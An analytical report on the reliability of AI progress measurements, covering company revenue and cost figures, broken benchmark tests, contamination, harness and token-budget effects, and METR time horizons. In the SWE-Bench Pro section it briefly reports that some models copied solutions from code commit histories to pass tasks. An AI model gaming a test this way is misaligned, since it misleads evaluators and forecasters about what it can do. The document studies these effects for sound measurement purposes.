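| Total operating costs, 2025 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 1.30 |
| Revenue, second quarter 2026 (projection) | 10.9 | 11.56 | 1.06 |
| Operating profit, second quarter 2026 (projection) | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 | 1.01 |

The revenue and compute figures were within 7%, which is far better than most estimates of training compute. The estimate of total costs was much further off. Epoch AI had added revenue to a projected loss that excluded depreciation, and the filed costs included a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Even without the settlement, the filed costs were 15% above the estimate. The profit estimate was the least accurate because profit is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot.

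This is good evidence for the accuracy of press reports about Anthropic. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) also notes that the filing confirmed a series of Reuters exclusives. The evidence is weaker for reports about companies that are not about to go public, where journalists may have only one person's account of a document.

Filed figures also differ in how firm they are. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a share prospectus, but quarterly accounts can be unaudited. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

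### What an exact total leaves open

Even an accurate spending total doesn't show how much compute went into research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion first-half compute bill on serving paying customers. It estimates that free access took at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the bill, so any test of a research compute forecast would still rely on an estimate.

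Spending also doesn't translate directly into a number of chips. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss largely on $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear deals. An analyst who divided the quarter's spending by the usual price of a chip hour would overestimate how many chips Anthropic had used.

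Commitments to future spending don't belong in a record of what Anthropic has already spent. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases from Anthropic's November filing, and cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade. Much of the larger total is for commitments that run to 2045, so the difference doesn't mean that planned spending nearly doubled. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027.

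### Annualised revenue and booked revenue

News reports about AI companies often give revenue as a run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. Booked revenue, by contrast, is what a company records in its accounts for sales over a completed period.

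Run rate and booked revenue differ widely when a company grows quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion by the end of 2025, but the company booked only $4.6 billion that year. Both figures can be right because the run rate was lower earlier in the year. They also give different growth rates. The run rate rose ninefold during 2025, while booked revenue was 11.9 times that of 2024. A correct forecast of 2025 revenue would seem too low by about half if an analyst scored it against the year-end run rate.

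Booked revenue and run rate come closer together as growth slows. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives run rates of about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. The October rise is based largely on one 28-day window, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Anthropic warns that holidays can affect the run rate and that it can include sales to customers later found to have broken the company's rules. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the company's estimate that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue.

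### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but its audited results for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, based on reporting by the writer Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, which also implies about $17 billion for 2025. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since OpenAI has other suppliers and its payments to Microsoft may cover more than compute.

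The newest revenue figures are less secure. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September 2026, but that another report gave $70 billion. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with revenue for the whole quarter, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* puts at $10 billion. A pace of $70 billion a year would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving only about $2.1 billion each for July and August, or $25 billion a year. You and Bye had already put the run rate above $40 billion in August.

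The $70 billion might still be correct under another definition, such as one that counts signed contracts, but nobody can use it to score a forecast without knowing the definition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion again two months later, which makes the lower figure more believable. But the $10 billion for the quarter came from one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. Several outlets that repeat a number from the same investor call count as one observation.

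Accounting differences also bias comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and then pays the platform its share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of such sales, according to Epoch AI. A $100 purchase would therefore have added $100 to Anthropic's revenue but $20 to OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported about $7 billion more revenue than OpenAI. Applying OpenAI's old rule to Anthropic would have erased that lead only if cloud platforms brought in more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

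The same problem affects a forecast in Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI*, which extrapolated annualised revenue and found that Anthropic could take the lead by mid-2026. To score the forecast precisely, an analyst would have to apply one accounting rule to both companies and find the month in which Anthropic's adjusted revenue passed OpenAI's.

### The price of a fixed capability

Progress models also predict how quickly a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected data on the price of running benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also noted that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

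Companies usually charge per token, but a user pays for enough tokens to finish the job. Price per completed task is:

price per task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Reasoning models can use many more tokens than their predecessors, so the price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to complete a task, so the task costs 2 cents. A year later, its successor costs $4 per million tokens but uses 10,000 tokens on the same task, which raises the price to 4 cents. After another year, the next model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 8,000, so the task costs 1.6 cents.

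The price per token fell by 80% over the two years. The price per task doubled in the first year, fell by 60% in the second, and ended 20% lower. A study of only the first year would report that AI was becoming more expensive, while a study of only the second would report a steep fall. The result also depends on which model the analyst prices. If the first model stayed on sale, the cheapest way to complete the task never cost more than 2 cents, even when the newest model cost 4 cents.

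Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because it has a lower price and uses tokens more efficiently. Buyers would need to run the same tasks on both models to confirm this, and the saving would vary with the tasks they chose.

Prices also include the seller's margin, so they are an unreliable guide to technical efficiency. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took 88% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15% a year later, so the serving cost per dollar of sales fell to about a sixth. If Anthropic had sold the same mix of services in both periods, its costs would have fallen by a factor about six times as large as its prices did, and a backtest that used prices to measure falling costs would have missed most of the change.

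## How far can a benchmark score be from what a model can do?

Many progress models predict benchmark scores directly, and people who track the price of a fixed capability need those scores to show that the capability has stayed the same. Three kinds of error can make a score differ from what an AI model can do. Faulty questions usually make the score too low. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes it too high. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, software harness and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's performance, and weak elicitation makes the score too low. Scores also have random error because every test has a limited number of questions.

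### Tests that reject correct answers

In each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a bug report from an open-source Python project and must fix the code. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping those that seemed fair.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear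 in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The faulty 59.4% of the 138 problems comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no honest solution can pass those 82, and the other 418 are all fair and solvable, the highest honest score is 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would mean that the leading model had already solved 97% of the fair problems.

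The first of those assumptions is too strong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model gave, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If the leading model also passed 31 such problems, they contributed 6.2 points to its score of 80.9%, and it solved 89% of the fair problems, not 97%. Faulty tests lower a score and memorised details raise it, so the total can look reasonable even when both errors are large.

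### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

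By the same calculation, the ceiling should be 72.6% if we use the agents' labels, or 65.9% if we use the engineers'. But the best models had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents called broken, or at least 105 that the engineers called broken.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the calculation raises the ceiling to 75–77%, still below 80.3%. On the remaining tasks, models must have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the answer or found it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models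 copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

The engineers and agents may also have been too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of every task, which classed 15% to 24% as unsolvable. That puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%, so a score of 80.3% could be below it. The three audits' estimates of the share of defective tasks differ by up to 19 percentage points, so any ceiling calculated from a single audit is rough.

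The faults are still too small to explain the growth in scores. Leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Progress would look slowest if all the early passes were on sound tasks and the later models passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. Even then, the share of sound tasks solved would have doubled, from 35% to 70%.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an even higher error rate, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to systems-analysis.ru, the update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

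If all of those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old benchmark was 58%. If only the errors first flagged as fatal did, it was about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected benchmark, which confirms that the errors had lowered them, while rankings stayed broadly similar. The size of the rise is a less reliable measure of how much the errors had lowered scores, because Epoch AI also removed some problems and a model's score depends on which ones remain.

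Audits are better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its first audit because o3 often failed them. A problem with tests so lax that o3 passed every time would not have been included. A ceiling based on such an audit therefore corrects for only part of the error.

### How to detect contamination

One way to detect contamination is to ask a model for the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per problem to try different prompts. GPT-5 could see the reference solution, so a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number. When OpenAI ran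 the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway.

A fresh parallel test measures the gain more directly, by showing how far the score falls on new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a public test of primary-school arithmetic. They compared the difficulty of the two sets using measures such as how often people solved the problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, but that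 the most advanced models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Contamination therefore affected comparisons between models more than the best score, which most forecasts use.

That result may not apply to newer tests. OpenAI's examples from SWE-bench Verified involve leading models, and memory helps more with that benchmark's problems than with arithmetic. A model that remembers the required function name can pass a test that a better programmer who doesn't know the name would fail.

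Testers can also use questions that nobody had answered when the model was trained. Epoch AI gives models unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of 29 October 2026, no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before any of the solutions appeared, so a model can't have succeeded by remembering a published solution. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, so there is no obvious maximum to compare the percentage solved with. Once developers train models on newer data, models could also solve the 17 problems from memory.

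Keeping a test's questions off the internet reduces contamination but makes faults harder to find. Anyone can inspect a public SWE-bench problem and dispute its tests, but outsiders couldn't check most of FrontierMath's problems, which were unpublished. Epoch AI completed the original three tiers in February 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, and corrected them 16 months later.

A gap between public and private scores doesn't prove contamination either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the main test set, which is not public. The model might have benefited from seeing the public games, or those games might be easier.

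### When Artificial Analysis changed its index

The same problem makes changes to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, hard to interpret. The index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis revised it repeatedly in 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. In August, it introduced new grader models (the AI models that mark open-ended answers) and attributed a slight rise in scores to more robust grading. In September, it added two tests, dropped a science test on which the leading models had no room left to improve, and gave more weight to private questions to prevent gaming.

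The grader update is a small example of scores changing while the models tested stayed the same. Costa cites research in which replacing the AI judge changed the scores for a fixed set of answers. A forecast of an index value can therefore come true or fail because the company that publishes the index updated its software.

Artificial Analysis announced that version 5 of its index, released on 27 October, was the first to draw mostly on private datasets. The weights in its published methodology suggest a private share of about 60%. Open-weight models fell relative to closed ones, which may mean that their earlier scores depended on contamination or on developers tuning them to public tests.

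But the tests also became harder, and that alone can widen a gap. Suppose that neither a closed model nor an open model has seen any of the questions, and that the closed model's odds of solving any task are 2.7 times the open model's. On an easy test they might score 95% and 88%, a gap of 7 points. On a harder test the same difference in odds would give 50% and 27%, a gap of 23 points, even though their relative ability hasn't changed.

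The pattern across individual tests doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The widest gaps between open and closed models were reportedly on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-knowledge questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific tasks at a computer's command line. Neither test is private, so secrecy can't explain those gaps. But a newly published test may also be free of contamination for a while, and would then expose inflated scores on older tests just as a private one would. A better comparison would use public and private questions of equal difficulty. AutomationBench, a set of office software tasks, might allow this, because Artificial Analysis uses a private portion of 657 tasks from a larger benchmark. If the gap between open and closed models were no wider on the private tasks than on the public ones, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

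Other estimates give some reason to doubt that contamination had hidden a very large gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used earlier versions of the index to measure how long after a closed model each leading open model reached the same level. The lag shrank from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 using its own capability index. The two recent estimates are close, but both indexes rely on public benchmarks, so contamination could have shortened both lags.

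At least one forecast of a specific date depends on this gap. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted when they would reach the frontier. Anyone checking the prediction will have to choose a version of the index, and a model that matches the best closed models on the old tests may not match them on the new ones.

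### One model, one day, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two very different ARC-AGI-3 results for it on the same day. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

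A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the task. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

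| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The adapter made more difference than the reasoning setting. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

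OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

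OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but its argument is reasonable because it trains its models to work with these settings and uses the same settings in its own products. The Standard harness, however, is meant to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and a feature designed by one company could give that company's models an unfair advantage.

The serious mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives an improvement of 92 points. The improvement is 55 points, still very large, when both models use the Standard harness, and about 60 points (from 38.3% to 98.6%) when both use OpenAI's settings, although Sol's 38.3% is for the public games.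 The choice of harness greatly affects each score but has much less effect on the growth between them, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout.

### Larger computing budgets

Token limits, like harnesses, can hold a model back in a test. Many testers limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), most of whose researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of raising these limits. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In both conditions, models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space and could submit an answer up to 999 times, but in only one did they learn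 whether each submission was correct.

The average gains over the budgets that testers normally use differed widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
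| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens didn't help, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The small gain on TerminalBench is harder to interpret, because the budget rose by only a third and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Published budgets for the two coding benchmarks vary, and McFadyen and colleagues calculated the gains from the largest. A TerminalBench score obtained with the smallest budget, about 0.9 million tokens, could be further below what the model can do.

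Models also differ widely around these averages. For FrontierMath, the average is 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0, based on only 12 problems, so an analyst couldn't correct an old FrontierMath score by adding 12 points.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Across the benchmarks, newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks within their reach more reliably. Gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

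Some of their results suggest the opposite. Newer models gained less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench because they were more often right the first time. They also gained less on all five benchmarks from splitting the budget between ten separate attempts. A test that allows only one submission may therefore understate older models more than newer ones, so the direction of the drift depends on which restriction the testers keep.

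A generous test can also overstate the results a user would get. In this experiment, a task with a right or wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions doubled the success rate when the model was told whether each answer was right, and raised it by 39% when it wasn't told. A user whose question nobody has answered before has nobody to tell them which attempt is correct. Extra attempts are more realistic for code, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works.

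### Which score does a forecast predict?

A score under fixed conditions measures how well a model does with a particular harness, budget and number of attempts, while the best attainable score is what it could reach with whatever setup works best. Fixed conditions are suitable for measuring growth, but someone who needs to know whether a well-funded attacker could misuse a model cares more about the best attainable score.

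Nobody can measure a model's best possible score directly, because someone may always find a better setup. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 before Nvidia built a harness that let it clear every level. The highest published score is therefore a lower limit on what was possible when the model came out.

Suppose a forecaster predicted in early 2026 that a model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. The forecast is correct if judged by Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, but wrong if judged by its result with the Standard harness. Both results are accurate, so more precise measurement would not settle the question. A forecaster has to state which kind of score they are predicting and, for a score under fixed conditions, name the conditions.

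The UK's AI Security Institute limited the number of tokens models could use when it estimated how quickly AI was improving at cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its estimate that the length of task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months "given a 2.5M token limit". The institute said that without the limit, the newest models would succeed so often that it could no longer calculate the task length reliably.

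### Random error in a score

Even with sound questions, no contamination and fixed settings, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the binomial distribution gives the standard error of its score:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 80.9% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from sampling is √(0.809 × 0.191 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far, to 3.4 points either side of the score. The formula doesn't account for the faulty problems, which are worth 16.4 points, so a published margin of error that covers only sampling can be much too narrow.

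Smaller tests have larger errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which supplies a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 6.2 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, but this may not reduce the error much. The standard error is then between 3.6 and 6.2 points. If all the tasks are equally hard for the model, the 198 runs count as separate questions and the error is 3.6 points. If the model always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks, and the error stays at 6.2 points.

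The formula also includes error from the choice of tasks, which is irrelevant to some backtests. Costa distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of tasks that the questions represent. If a forecast concerns the score on those exact 66 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error and only the variation between runs matters. OpenAI told Fortune magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the run, the harness and the model version. A forecast about general programming ability has to allow for the choice of tasks as well.

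As with time horizons, much of this luck cancels out when an analyst compares two models that took the same test.

### How an error bends a trend

An error's effect on a forecast depends on whether the error changes over time. The table covers a series of models whose clean score, under the first year's harness and budget, rises by 10 points a year. It shows what an analyst would record under three kinds of error.

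| | Clean score | Constant error | Growing contamination | Improving harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 45 | 42 | 45 |
| Year 3 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Year 4 | 60 | 65 | 69 | 75 |
| Points gained per year | 10 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Year in which the line reaches 80 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The constant error adds 5 points to each year's score. It leaves the growth rate unchanged and makes the forecast date half a year too early, no matter how far away the target is. Contamination tends to grow as a benchmark's questions spread across the internet and into training data. In the table, it adds nothing in the first year and 9 points in the fourth, which makes growth look 30% faster than it was. The error in the forecast date then increases as the target gets further away.

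The last column is wrong only for some forecasts. For a forecast about models under the first year's conditions, better harnesses have exaggerated growth by half. For a forecast of the best attainable score, the improvement is real and the clean column is wrong. A fixed-budget test would then understate growth if newer models use extra tokens better. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range to show how far the trend depends on the budget.

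Faulty questions can distort a trend even if the faults never change. If correct answers are always marked wrong on 16.4% of problems, a model that can solve 30% of fair problems scores 25%, 5 points too low, and one that can solve 90% scores 75%, 15 points too low. The error is a constant proportion of the score, so it would shift a line fitted to the logarithm of the score without changing its slope. On the ordinary percentage scale, it makes growth look slower, and the score cannot rise above 83.6%.

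Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and the slowdown was one reason OpenAI examined the remaining failures. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those scores could have concluded that AI coding ability was levelling off, even though much of the remaining gap to 100% consisted of problems whose tests could reject a correct fix.

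## How precise are time horizons and combined capability indices?

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so forecasters who need a measure that can keep rising often use time horizons or indices that combine many benchmarks. Analysts calculate both by fitting curves to test results, so any errors from faulty questions and unsuitable harnesses carry over. The fitting adds further errors, which are largest for the most advanced models.

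### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It records each task's length as the geometric mean (an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples) of the times from successful attempts. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one task, writing code to match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

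Each AI model then attempts every task, usually eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of both that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

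In a March 2026 note, METR gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before. The note's figures also imply that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, so the slope is about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts a success rate of 98% on a one-minute task, 91% on a 15-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task.

### Too few long tasks

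The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart, so the interval spans about 15 months of progress. The interval also includes METR's estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was about half the estimate for Opus 4.6. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models, but that nobody knows by how much or whether the apparent acceleration was real.

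To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used for the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. The newer task set has none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The fitted success rate for Opus 4.6 is still 37% at the longest task length, so the data do little to constrain the curve beyond its midpoint.

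METR calculates the interval around a time horizon with a bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval therefore reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the individual runs. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

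A few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. The large drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On one of these tasks, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

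Contamination could produce that pattern, although Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks the model is especially good at tasks that involve optimising something. If so, both horizons are legitimate results for slightly different mixtures of work.

### How long does a task take a person?

The bootstrap treats each task's length as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.46 on the log10 scale. The length of a task timed by one person is therefore less certain than the compute of a training run in Epoch AI's Confident class, which has a standard deviation of 0.29. Timing four people on the task would halve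 the error.

These errors make the longest recorded task lengths too high on average, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. If a suite has more 15-hour tasks than 27-hour ones, a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that somebody did slowly than a longer one that somebody did quickly. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out that the true effect is zero.

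In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' own peers, and was less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks were. He thinks readers can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

A biased sample would shift every horizon, but it would distort the growth rate only if the bias changed with task length. The bias might change in this way because METR averages only the times from successful attempts. On hard tasks, the people who finish are probably faster than those who give up, which would make the recorded length too short, the opposite of the error from noise.

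METR has conceded part of the criticism. In its March note, it calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model and lists people's failed attempts among the things its calculation ignores. However, measuring the noise doesn't address the alleged bias, because timing the same people more precisely wouldn't make them more representative.

### The shape of the curve

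The logistic curve assumes that a model almost never fails very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. The fitting calculation penalizes a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as heavily as a failure on a task at 50%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

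METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the results, and tested how well several of them predicted a model's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate of these was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

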